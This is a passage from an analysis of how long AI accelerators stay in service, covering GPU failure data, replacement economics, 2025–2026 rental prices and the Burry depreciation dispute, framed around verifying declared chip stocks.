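Min and colleagues analyzed 19,319 GPUs that entered service before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed, and the rest either left service without failing or were still working at the end of the study. Failures in which the GPU lost contact with its host clustered around three and a half years, as did one of two groups of memory failures. GPUs installed from 2016 on failed for different reasons, and few had failed by the end of the study. Heat affected survival throughout. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the older GPUs, finds lower survival in the top cage of each cabinet than in the bottom one.

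Oak Ridge kept using the older GPUs that it could not replace, even though they failed more often, and this is especially relevant to a verifier. In a simplified calculation, Zimmer and colleagues assume one failure a day among the 9,500 newer GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 older ones, or about 4% and 20% a year. Oak Ridge gave the older GPUs more of the small jobs and the jobs that did not need a GPU. Titan ran for another two years. HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) gives its decommissioning date as August 1, 2019, by which time its successor, Summit, was already running.

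### Could wear-out alone force retirement by year five or six?

| Hardware | Period observed | Annual rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,688 K20X GPUs, Titan | Peak of the card defect | 23% | Nodes lost, usually until staff replaced the GPU |
| 16,384 H100s, Llama 3 | 54 days | 9% | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory |
| About 32,000 GPUs, later Meta run | One training run | 3% | Interruptions from GPU computation and memory |
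| 448 A100s, Delta | 895 days | 0.4% | GPUs replaced |
| 608 H100s, Delta | 146 days | 0.8% | GPUs replaced |

About 13% of the surviving hardware would have to fail permanently each year for half of a cohort (hardware that entered service in the same period) to fail within five years. Only Titan's worst failure rate was higher than that. Even if every GPU interruption in the Llama 3 run had destroyed a chip, 62% of the H100s would still work after five years at that rate, and 57% after six. At Delta's failure rates, more than 95% would still work.

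The assumed failure rate makes a large difference to a verifier. In the earlier example, a party declares 100,000 accelerators in 2026 and removes 40,000 of them in 2031. A verifier who assumed that 9% of chips fail permanently each year would expect about 38,000 to have died by then and might see little reason to question the removals. At 1% a year, the expected number is about 4,900, which leaves some 35,000 removals that breakage does not explain. Most of those would have to be the owner's choice, and the chips would probably still work.

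The strongest evidence on the other side is IBM's report, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI infrastructure. Many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The figure is not specific to GPUs, and repaired machines go back into service, but it suggests that keeping accelerators running takes a steady supply of parts and labor. On Titan, replacement GPUs ran short within about four years. An owner who can no longer repair failed chips might retire the whole cohort, even though most of it still works.

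A manufacturing defect could also shorten a cohort's life, as it nearly did on Titan. Such a defect should leave evidence. On Titan, the failures were concentrated in one batch and in the hottest positions, and the manufacturer helped identify the cause. A party that removed half its accelerators at year four and blamed a defect could reasonably be expected to produce similar records and the dead cards.

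Ordinary wear-out therefore probably would not force most accelerators out of service before year five or six. Experience with scientific supercomputers supports this. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, notes that computing centers have received a new machine roughly every five years, and that supercomputers are most stable on the day they are turned off. The blogger Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer, which ran more than 27,000 of Nvidia's V100s from 2018 to 2024, had needed a second full set. That is weaker evidence than a count of replacements, because Oak Ridge could have replaced thousands without his finding out.

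The failure records for current AI chips end well before year five. The longest here covers two and a half years of A100s on Delta, and the H100 record covers less than five months. For the newer B200, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 GPUs over 55 days, or about 76 GPU-years. At a permanent failure rate of 1% a year, fewer than one chip would be expected to fail in that time. The study also found that node exclusions did not correspond one-to-one with hardware defects. None of these records would reveal a wear-out phase that began in year four, and Titan's much older GPUs, with 6 GB of memory each, are a weak guide to whether current chips will have one.

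## When it pays to replace a working accelerator

Since most accelerators could probably run past year five or six, the owner usually decides when they leave service. Keeping an old chip pays as long as its revenue exceeds its running cost plus the value of the power and space it uses. The original price makes no difference, because that money is gone whether the chip runs or not. Book value makes no difference either, because it doesn't change what the chip could earn, though executives may want to avoid the loss that comes with scrapping a GPU early.

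CoreWeave is a cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Nitin Agrawal explained that a typical first contract lasts five years and brings in more than enough to repay the debt on the GPUs. After that, the rent only has to cover the cost of running them.

### With power to spare

Electricity is a small part of what a GPU earns. The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's specifications for power and for dense 16-bit throughput (speed at the arithmetic commonly used in training, without a shortcut that skips zeros). It assumes that electricity costs $0.07 per kilowatt-hour and that cooling and other losses add 30%. For the A100, that gives:

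0.4 kW × 1.3 × $0.07 ≈ $0.04 an hour

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Dense 16-bit throughput (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Electricity per hour | $0.04 | $0.06 | $0.09 |
| Rent per hour, late 2026 | $1.06 | $2.74 | $8.92 |

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the H100 rent, from an index of mid-October transactions with "neoclouds", companies like CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. The B200 rent is for early December and comes from the data firm Ornn, as reported in 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). The A100 rent is an assumption, set at the median posted price in November for GPUs older than the A100, from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

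Even at $1.06 an hour, the A100 earns about 29 times what its electricity costs. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server draws up to 6.5 kW in total, which raises the electricity cost to about $0.07 per GPU. If staff, repairs and networking add another $0.20, the rent would still have to fall by about three quarters before switching the A100 off made sense, unless there was a better use for its power and space.

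The owner could also sell the chip, so the calculation should include its resale price. Resale prices are much less well documented than rents. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who founded the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, mentions a trade in certified refurbished GPUs but gives no prices. IntuitionLabs reports that a new 80 GB H100 card cost about $31,000 in August 2026, and a used one should normally sell for less. An H100 rented out continuously at $2.74 an hour earns about $23,500 a year after electricity. An owner who expects to keep it rented out for another 16 months would therefore earn more than the price of a new card and would have little reason to sell.

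### With a fixed number of megawatts

The calculation changes if the site has no spare power, because every old chip then takes up electricity that a newer one could use. With 30% overhead, one megawatt can run:

| | A100s | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,923 | 1,099 | 769 |
| Combined throughput (quadrillion operations a second) | 600 | 1,087 | 1,731 |
| Combined rent per hour | $2,040 | $3,010 | $6,860 |

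An owner who uses the chips for its own work would get 2.9 times the throughput from the same power by replacing A100s with B200s. An owner who rents them out would get 3.4 times the revenue. But the B200s still have to be bought, so their price does count. For each old chip, the owner should compare:

old rent − old electricity

with

*n* × (new rent − new electricity − new chip's price per hour of expected use)

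where *n* is the number of new chips that can run on the power of one old one. For a B200, *n* is 0.4 if it replaces an A100 and 0.7 if it replaces an H100.

中财网 reports that cloud companies can recover their investment in chips in about nine months at current rents. For a B200 rented at $8.92 an hour, this implies a cost of roughly $60,000, or $1.37 an hour over five years of constant use. After subtracting that and $0.09 for electricity, each B200 earns $7.46 an hour. An A100 earns $1.02 an hour after electricity, but it uses 40% as much power as a B200, and using that power for B200s would earn $2.98. An H100 earns $2.68 and uses 70% as much power as a B200, which would earn $5.22 if used for B200s. On these figures, the owner should replace both the A100 and the H100 with B200s.

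Whether replacement pays depends heavily on what B200s will rent for over the next five years. If the older chips' rents stay where they are, replacing the A100 pays only if the B200 averages more than about $4.00 an hour, and replacing the H100 only if it averages more than about $5.30. In early March 2026 the B200 rented for $2.31 on the Ornn index, according to the investor Tunguz, well below both thresholds. By April it had reached $4.95, enough to justify replacing the A100 but not the H100. An owner who expects B200 rents to fall back might reasonably keep its H100s. But the older chips' rents would probably fall as well, which would weaken the case for keeping them.

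Including the power used by the rest of the server changes the comparison little. IntuitionLabs puts the maximum draw of an eight-GPU B200 system at about 14.3 kW, so server power per GPU would be 0.45 times as high for an A100 as for a B200, rather than 0.4 times. The calculation also leaves out interest on the purchase, the labor of swapping the machines and the rent lost while the racks stand empty, all of which favor keeping the old chips.

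### Rents since 2023

Rents for the H100 fell steeply after 2023 and then recovered. The investment firm Activant Capital reports hourly rates of $8 or more during the shortage of 2023. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month, gives the price of a one-year H100 contract as $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Before the recovery, most people in the market expected rents for the H100 and H200 (Nvidia's "Hopper" generation) to drop considerably as the newer "Blackwell" chips, such as the B200, became available.

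| Chip and type of price | Source | Sample | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, hourly rates | Activant Capital | – | $8 or more (2023) |
| H100, one-year contracts | SemiAnalysis | Over 100 market participants | $1.70 (October 2025), $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100, transactions | EconoTimes | Neoclouds | $2.74 (October 2026) |
| H100, advertised rates | EconoTimes | 36 listings from 34 providers | $3.53 (October 2026) |
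| B200, Ornn index | Tunguz | – | $2.31 (early March 2026), $4.95 (April 2026) |
| B200, Ornn index | 中财网 | – | $6.38 (about September 2026), $8.92 (early December 2026) |
| GPUs from 2024 on, posted on-demand median | Sarı | 17 models and 75 providers across all three groups | $2.12 (October 2024), $5.45 (November 2026) |
| GPUs from 2020 to 2023, posted on-demand median | Sarı | As above | $1.35 (October 2024), $1.60 (November 2026) |
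| Older GPUs, posted on-demand median | Sarı | As above | $1.77 (October 2024), $1.06 (November 2026) |

These series measure different things, so joining them into one line would be misleading. In October 2026, the median advertised price of an H100 was 29% higher than the transaction price. SemiAnalysis explains that providers change their on-demand prices only occasionally, so when the market weakens, GPUs sit idle before prices fall. Most rental business is done under contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself, which gives it good information but also a stake in the market.

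Sarı's medians have a different weakness, because the mix of listings changes. The newest group includes the RTX 5090, which Nvidia released in January 2025, so part of the group's rise since October 2024 must come from new models joining it. Even two indexes for the same chip can disagree. 中财网 reports that the B200's price rose by 40% in three months on Ornn's index but only moderately on SemiAnalysis' index. SemiAnalysis combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with contract surveys, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

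The direction of prices in 2026 is clearer than their level. Li says that on-demand prices at neoclouds fell for all chips in 2025 and turned upward in January, and that prices for the A100, H100 and B200 had each risen 15% to 20% in 2026 by the time of the interview. However, the median posted price of GPUs from before 2020 has fallen by 40% since October 2024 despite the shortage, which suggests that chips eventually become too old to benefit from scarcity.

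### What CoreWeave reports about older chips

CoreWeave's contracts are good evidence about service life because they commit particular GPUs to several more years of work. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Michael Intrator said that a customer with more than 10,000 H100s had renewed its contract two quarters before it expired, at a price within 5% of the original. According to the *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, average H100 prices ended 2025 within 10% of where they had started, while A100 prices rose. The *CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call* reported that prices for the A100, H100, H200 and L40 had risen from the previous quarter. CoreWeave raised prices by about another 25% in July.

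One A100 contract runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia introduced the chip. If CoreWeave installed those A100s in 2022, they will have been in service for about seven years when the contract ends, longer than the six-year depreciation lives most hyperscalers use. For a verifier, a signed contract is better evidence than a depreciation schedule, because it covers specific machines and the owner can't revise it alone.

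CoreWeave has an interest in presenting its older chips as valuable, since it borrows against its GPUs and investors worry about how long they will last. Its executives also disagreed slightly in August. Intrator said prices for earlier generations were at or above their level of "years ago", while Agrawal compared them with prices about a year ago. Agrawal added that only a very limited part of the fleet was up for renewal, so the early renewals may not be typical of those to come when more contracts expire.

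SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before. By November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had told investors that customers were renewing long-term Hopper leases at up to twice the original price, even as Nvidia shipped its newer Vera Rubin systems in volume, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Twice the original price is the maximum, not the average, and Nvidia benefits if buyers believe its chips keep their value.

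### What a fall in price implies

A fall in rent doesn't by itself mean that owners will retire a chip. The H100's rent fell by roughly three quarters between its 2023 peak and October 2025, if hourly and contract prices are at all comparable. At $1.70 an hour, it was still more than 25 times the cost of the chip's electricity. An owner who bought at the peak may have made a poor investment, which is why investors follow these prices, but switching the H100s off would have made it worse.

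Where power is limited, the case for replacing a chip depends on the gap between its rent and a newer chip's, so rising prices can bring retirements forward if they widen that gap. Tunguz reports that the B200's premium over the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour between March and April 2026. The H200's own rent rose from about $2.03 to $3.15, so its owner earned more than before but gave up more by not using the same power to run B200s. SemiAnalysis argues that higher rents extend the economic life of existing GPUs. That is true when owners have spare power or cannot get newer chips, but otherwise it is true only if old rents keep pace with new ones.

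### From frontier training to easier work

Old chips keep earning money partly because their owners can give them less demanding work. Training a frontier model uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, and a developer racing its competitors will usually want the newest ones. Inference consists of many separate requests, which an operator can spread over small groups of GPUs of different ages. Older GPUs can also be used for smaller models, fine-tuning and experiments, where a customer may accept waiting twice as long if the rent is low enough.

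CoreWeave keeps some GPUs, such as H100s, in use after their original contracts expire by moving them to a managed inference service, in which it runs the model and customers pay for the output. By August 2026, a few months after launch, bookings for the service had grown from $1 million to more than $100 million a year, and the company expected at least $250 million by the end of 2026. The service also runs on new chips, so these figures don't show how much work the old ones do.

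Redeploying an accelerator postpones its retirement, whether it moves from training to inference or the other way. SemiAnalysis notes that inference on very large models often runs best on the newest systems, which link 72 GPUs closely together, while H100s can offer the best value for some training. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that a five-year-old accelerator is no longer training models.

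### What makes an old chip hard to use

Owners can't add memory to a GPU, so needing more can be a reason to replace one that still works. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in 16-bit form. It fits on one B200, which has about 180 GB, but needs two 80 GB H100s or four 40 GB A100s. Splitting a model across chips slows them down because they have to exchange data constantly. Tunguz attributes part of the B200's premium to its memory and notes that jumps in its price have tended to coincide with releases of major models. This is only a correlation, but long inputs do need a lot of memory.

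The H100 can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers and the B200 with 4-bit ones, but the A100 supports neither format. Halving the size of the numbers saves memory and allows more operations per second. Running a model published in 8-bit form on an A100 often means converting it to 16 bits, which doubles its size. The A100's disadvantage is therefore larger in practice than the 16-bit figures above suggest.

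**Software.** Nvidia eventually stops supporting old chips in new versions of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its GPUs. In 2025 it dropped the V100, which dates from 2017. A V100 still works with earlier versions, but its owner gradually loses access to new models and tools that need newer ones. If Nvidia supports the A100 for about as long, support would end around 2028, before CoreWeave's A100 contract ends.

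**Cooling.** A100 and H100 servers are mostly air-cooled, while Nvidia's densest newer racks need liquid cooling. According to SemiAnalysis, 50 MW is enough for about 24,000 GPUs in these racks, or about 150 kW per 72-GPU rack. Many older halls can't supply that much power to one rack or remove the heat, which delays the replacement of the old servers for a while. But when the owner refits the hall, all the old servers have to leave together, including those worth running for another two years. A verifier would then see thousands of chips leave one site within a few weeks, and could ask for the building plans to check whether a refit explains it.

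### Power, chips and demand in late 2026

When power is scarce, owners retire old chips sooner if they can get new ones, but a shortage of new chips delays retirement. For most of 2026 the industry was short of both. In March, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and that high memory prices had led some operators to slow or abandon new deployments. In August, CoreWeave was still largely sold out of both old and new GPUs. An owner who can't get a B200 gains nothing by unplugging an A100, so the shortage of chips probably outweighed the shortage of power and kept most old accelerators running.

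This may be changing. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) still describes power as the bottleneck in November, and 中财网 reports a worry that the supply of chips will outgrow data centers' ability to install them. Owners would then have new chips waiting for power. If they had already paid for B200s and couldn't resell or return them, they could ignore the purchase price when deciding whether to replace older chips. Replacing an A100 would then pay at any B200 rent above about $2.60 an hour, compared with $4.00 when the B200 still has to be bought. For the H100, the threshold would fall from $5.30 to $3.90. Owners are therefore most likely to replace working accelerators early when they have plenty of chips but too little power.

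A fall in demand would lower the rent of new chips as well as old ones, and owners would probably cancel orders before they scrapped machines they had already paid for. Suppose the B200's rent fell to $2.31 and the A100's to $0.50. The A100 would earn $0.46 after electricity, and the B200 capacity that could replace it would earn only $0.34, so the owner should keep the A100. Retirements would speed up only if there were too few customers to keep the old chips busy, or if rents fell below the full cost of running them. Even then, an owner might store the chips and wait for demand to recover.

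By early December 2026, rents had not generally fallen, but there were signs of weaker demand. Brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* say that some AI startups rented more than they needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has handed back chips, that SpaceX has cut its Blackwell rents by more than a quarter, and that restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad may free up more capacity. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that GPU rents have risen this year while the price of AI output has plunged and growth in customers' spending has slowed. Under those conditions, companies that sell AI output can't keep paying higher and higher rents for long unless their chips produce more output per hour.

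A verifier could apply the replacement rule at each site by comparing deliveries of new chips with the available power. If a party declares 10,000 new B200s at a site that had no spare power and has gained none, about 25,000 A100s or 14,000 H100s should stop running there, whatever their depreciation schedule. If the party reports no such shutdown, the new chips are probably not running, or the site has more power than the party has reported.

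## The 2025 dispute over overstated earnings

The five- and six-year server lives in the cloud companies' accounts look reasonable if older chips can keep earning for years. In a series of posts on X in November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of stretching those lives to raise reported profits. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Fortune (2025) reported that month that he expected depreciation to be $176 billion too low between 2026 and 2028, and profits to be 26.9% too high at Oracle and 20.8% too high at Meta. The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech's Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings* gives 2028 as the year for both percentages.

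The argument has four steps:

1. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips about every year.
2. Older chips therefore lose their economic value within two to three years.
3. The hyperscalers spread the cost of the chips over five or six years.
4. Their annual depreciation is therefore too low and their profits are too high.

The companies publish their depreciation periods of five or six years, so nobody disputes those figures. The disagreement is mostly about whether frequent new releases shorten a chip's life to two or three years.

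Most of the participants had money at stake. Parameter reports that Burry had disclosed put options against Nvidia worth $187 million at the end of September 2025. These options gain value when Nvidia's share price falls. Nvidia would lose sales if its customers decided that its chips were useful for only three years. Meta and Oracle, the two companies that Burry singled out, said little publicly. Fortune reported that Meta did not respond and that Oracle declined to comment. Much of the early defense therefore came from Nvidia, which sells the chips but doesn't decide how its customers depreciate them.

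### How much profit depends on the estimate

Suppose a company starts buying $20 billion of AI servers every year and earns $50 billion a year before depreciating them. For simplicity, it takes a full year's charge in the year of purchase and expects no resale value. Its profit before tax depends on the useful life it chooses:

| Year | Three-year life | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
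| 1 | 43.3 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| 6 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

*Profit before tax, in billions of dollars.*

In year 3, a six-year life gives a profit one third higher than a three-year life and 14% higher than a four-year life. The difference disappears by year 6, when the company charges a sixth of the cost of each of six years' purchases. That adds up to the cost of one full year's purchases, the same as charging a third for each of three years. A longer life therefore raises profit only while a company's equipment is young or while it buys more each year than the year before. The hyperscalers are in this position, so the choice should matter most from 2026 to 2028.

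The six-year column assumes that the company keeps its servers for six years. If it scrapped the first cohort at the end of year 3, half of that cohort's cost, or $10 billion, would still be on the books, and the company would have to expense it by then. Its profit for year 3 would fall from $40 billion to $30 billion. A hyperscaler that switched off its AI chips in bulk after three years would have trouble keeping that out of its results.

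News reports of Burry's posts give his totals but not his full calculations. The National Law Review comes closest to explaining his method, attributing the $176 billion to cutting the useful lives of GPUs from the four to six years now in use to the two to three years Burry considers realistic. *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom* (Friedman, 2026) describes the same comparison and names Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as the companies accused.

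The total works out to about $59 billion a year, and a rough calculation can test whether that is plausible. If the companies depreciated equipment over six years when the right life was three, they would record too little depreciation on equipment less than three years old, by a sixth of its purchase price each year. They would record too much, by the same fraction, on equipment between three and six years old, which should already be fully depreciated. The gap would therefore reach $59 billion a year if the five companies together had about $350 billion more of the younger equipment than of the older.

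Spending is probably high enough to make the $176 billion total plausible if chips have a short life. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft spent roughly $27 billion on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, and at that rate it alone would buy about $330 billion of them in three years. Some of that money goes to ordinary servers, to which a three-year life may not apply. But spending has grown so fast that, assuming a short life, the total may even be low. The size of the total is not evidence that chips have such a short life.

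According to Shitty Sits' *The Useful Life Question*, Microsoft's 2022 extension alone added about $3.7 billion to operating income, and the company owned far less equipment then than it does now.

### Whether yearly releases shorten a chip's life

A release schedule doesn't determine how long owners keep what they buy. A company could replace a sixth of its chips every year, always with the newest generation, and still keep each chip for six years.

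Burry's argument therefore also depends on a claim about efficiency, which the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives sets out in *The Depreciation Battleground*. Nvidia used to introduce a new generation every 18 to 24 months and now does so every year, and each generation does more work for the same total cost of ownership, including power. If the improvement is large enough, running the old chips no longer makes economic sense, and the long service of earlier generations is a poor guide to how long current ones will last. As the earlier comparison of A100s and B200s showed, this reasoning holds best when an owner is short of power and can get the new chips.

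Burry cited an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "I didn't want to get stuck with massive scale of one generation." Nadella explained that successive Nvidia systems differ so much in their power and cooling needs that he did not want to build gigawatts of data centers suited to only one of them. Burry took this as a sign that Microsoft did not believe its own accounts, which spread the cost of servers over up to six years and the cost of buildings over 15.

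MBI Deep Dives reads Nadella's remark as about the pace of purchases. A company can avoid buying too much of one generation and still expect to use what it has bought for six years, first for training frontier models and then for less demanding work. This seems the better reading, since Nadella was explaining what he wanted to build, not when he would remove anything. MBI Deep Dives discloses being on the other side of Burry's bet, but Microsoft's later conduct also fits this reading. In July 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts worried about overbuilding that CPUs and GPUs have fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed.

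If Microsoft follows Nadella's policy of spreading its purchases over several generations, each generation will make up a smaller share of its stock, and retirements should come in smaller batches. If a large part of Microsoft's declared accelerators suddenly disappeared, a verifier would then need an explanation other than retirement, such as the refitting of a building.

Critics of the six-year life also quote Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who joked in March 2025 that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping, "You couldn't give Hoppers away." Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites the line alongside Burry's estimates and concludes that Burry has the direction right, whatever the exact number. Taken literally, the joke predicted that the H100, a Hopper chip, would soon have no resale value. That prediction was wrong. A year later, rents for the H100 were rising even though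 Blackwell chips were widely available. Huang was promoting Blackwell when he made the joke, so he had good reason to make the older chips sound unattractive.

### Nvidia's reply

Eight months later, in November 2025, Nvidia had the opposite incentive and sent Wall Street analysts a memo defending its customers' accounting. The memo's central statement, quoted in Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*, was that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years based on how long the chips last and how heavily they are used. The American Bazaar reports that Nvidia also said A100s were still heavily used and had kept meaningful economic value well beyond two to three years. Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* reproduces a passage in which Nvidia wrote that some customers had lengthened their useful-life estimates because GPUs had stayed useful and profitable longer than expected,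 in many cases for six years or more.

The appeal to what customers do is circular, because Burry disputes their depreciation schedules. The claim about A100s is more useful because it is about actual chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, made a stronger version of it on an earnings call the same month, saying that A100s shipped six years earlier were still at full utilization and crediting improvements in Nvidia's software, according to Asianet Newsable. The oldest A100s were between five and six years old, so they had outlasted Burry's estimate of two to three years but could not yet confirm a six-year life. Any GPU that had already served for six years was of an earlier design.

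Kress's statement also leaves out chips that have been removed. Suppose an owner installed 10,000 A100s in 2020 and has since removed 4,000. If the remaining 6,000 are busy all day, the owner and Nvidia can both truthfully report full utilization. A verifier would need to know how many of the A100s originally installed are still in place, and Nvidia did not say.

Several analysts took Nvidia's side on the older chips. Fortune (2025), in December, summarized a note in which the research firm Alpine Macro gave three reasons to think that the fears were exaggerated:

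- Better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.
- Inference often doesn't need the latest hardware, so a larger number of old chips can take the place of a few new ones. Google was still running TPUs that were seven to eight years old at full utilization.
- Demand for AI chips in China remained "insatiable".

The software argument is weaker than it looks, because an improvement that doubles the speed of old and new chips alike leaves the old ones just as far behind. Google's TPUs are stronger evidence, because Google chose to keep old ones running past their six-year depreciation period even though it had access to newer ones. Again, it is unclear how many are left. Chinese demand supports the resale price of old chips, but chips sold to China keep working, possibly without appearing in any declaration.

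The newsletter MBI Deep Dives gives an example of the work that old GPUs can do. A video site might run a large model over every new upload at night to produce a compact numerical description of each video for search and recommendations. No user is waiting, so a 40-minute delay doesn't matter, and A100s that the company already owns are much faster and cheaper at the job than ordinary processors. In an earlier post, *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*, the newsletter estimated that passing chips down in this way extends their economic life from the two years that critics often cite to six or seven.

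Other analysts took intermediate positions. An analysis published by SiliconANGLE (2025) rejected a life of two to three years but predicted that Nvidia's faster releases would shorten the usual six years to five. The Dig, an accounting newsletter, had doubted the six-year life before Burry did, arguing in July 2024 that such a long estimate might not remain valid as data centers shifted from CPUs to GPUs. A change from six years to five, which Amazon made for part of its equipment, would matter to investors but would move a verifier's expected retirement date by only one year.

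Burry stood by the analysis. He denied comparing Nvidia to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. According to The Dig, he was comparing it to Cisco, which sold network equipment to companies that overbuilt during the dot-com boom. On the A100s, he answered that pointing to fully booked older chips "confuses physical utilization with value creation" (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2026). A chip can be in use all day and still earn too little to justify its price.

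### Losing value, earning less and switching off

With that reply, Burry accepted that the older chips were running. The two sides had been arguing about different claims, because "chips last two to three years" can mean that they lose their market value, that they earn less, or that owners switch them off, and only the last meaning is about retirement.

Suppose a company buys an accelerator for $30,000 and depreciates it evenly over six years. In its first year the accelerator earns $14,000 after running costs. Three years later newer chips have appeared, and it earns $6,000. A buyer offers only $8,000 for it, because they would have to remove it, ship it and find power for it.

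The chip has lost 73% of its market value and 57% of its annual earnings. But if its earnings held steady, it would earn $18,000 over the next three years, compared with $8,000 from selling it now. The owner will therefore keep running it unless they have a better use for the power and space. Burry was right about the chip's value, but a verifier who expected it to retire after three years for that reason would be wrong about the retirement date, which is what matters for the declaration.

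The accounts might not show the fall in value either. Book value at that point is $15,000, nearly twice what a buyer would pay. Rajgopal explains that under American rules a company writes equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling it, with no discount for delay, is less than book value. Here the owner expects at least $18,000, so there is no write-down. Companies usually apply the test to a whole group of assets, so profitable equipment can also prevent a write-down of unprofitable equipment. The absence of write-downs is therefore weak evidence that chips have kept their market value. It is better evidence that they have not been retired early, because an owner who scrapped the chip after three years would have to expense the remaining $15,000, less whatever it could recover.

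Conversely, a large write-down would not show that chips had left service, because the owner could record the loss and keep running them.

Burry may also be right about profits even if every chip runs for six years. A chip that moves from frontier training to bulk inference earns most of its money early, which straight-line depreciation ignores. MBI Deep Dives, which otherwise rejects Burry's case, concedes that the method flatters the companies' current profits. An accelerated method would charge more at the start. One common version, for an asset with a six-year life, charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21:

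| Year | Straight-line charge | Accelerated charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,500 | $6,000 |
| 2 | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $3,500 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| 5 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| 6 | $3,500 | $1,000 |

*For a chip that costs $21,000 and has no resale value.*

After three years, the accelerated method has charged $15,000 and the straight-line method $10,500. An investor who thinks the accelerated pattern is more accurate would say the company has overstated its profits on this chip by $4,500, without expecting the chip to retire any earlier. Cooper, who defends the companies' estimates as reasonable, also grants that early depreciation may be too low, though he blames the American rules rather than the companies.

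A verifier has more reason than an investor to use the published lives instead of Burry's shorter one, because assuming too short a life makes evasion easier. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators installed in 2026, a verifier who assumed a life of two and a half years would expect nearly all of them to be gone by the middle of 2029. A party could move 40,000 working chips to a secret site that year without making the verifier suspicious. Burry offered the short life as an estimate of how long the chips keep their value, and it may be correct for that purpose.

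### The specialist AI clouds

Jim Chanos, an investor who bet against Enron before it failed, raised a related concern about companies that mainly rent out GPUs. According to AllMind AI's summary, some of these providers make very thin profits even though they already depreciate their chips over long periods. Two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, replied that demand for their older GPUs was strong and that the chips were still profitable, often after being moved to inference.

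Thin profits make a company much more sensitive to the estimate. Suppose a GPU cloud has $12 billion of chips and earns $2.2 billion a year before depreciation but after all other costs, including interest. It makes $0.2 billion with a six-year life and loses $0.2 billion with a five-year one. The loss is $0.8 billion at four years and $1.8 billion at three. A one-year revision can therefore turn this company's profit into a loss, while a hyperscaler can absorb the revision with profits from advertising or software.

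Such a company has a strong motive to choose a long life, which its lenders have a strong motive to check. But even if Chanos is right and some of these clouds fail, their chips would still work, and lenders with a claim on the GPUs would most likely sell them or have someone else run them. A verifier would then have to track many ownership changes in a short time, possibly across borders, but few true retirements.

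### How the dispute developed

Burry later published higher estimates. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms* reports an average overstatement of 24% through 2028, with Oracle at up to 62%, Amazon at 31%, Meta at 30% and Microsoft at 16%. Finviz's *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting* gives a range of 48% to 62% for Oracle, depending on the server life Burry assumes, but puts Microsoft above 20%. The new estimates for Oracle are about double the original 26.9%.

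Both outlets also report his claim that the companies' profits would vanish if they depreciated AI chips over two and a half years. This is hard to reconcile with the average overstatement of 24%, because a company that overstated its profit by 24% would still have earned 81% of what it reported. Either the 24% is based on a longer chip life, or one of the two claims is wrong.

The later estimates include Burry's forecast that the companies will overstate their assets by more than $226 billion in total by 2028. He noted that a $50 billion write-off might look insignificant beside a company worth $3 trillion, but would look more significant later. Write-offs on that scale had not become part of the argument by September 2026. Cooper's example of a company taking a charge because of an optimistic estimate was still Amazon's $920 million charge, from almost a year before Burry's first posts.

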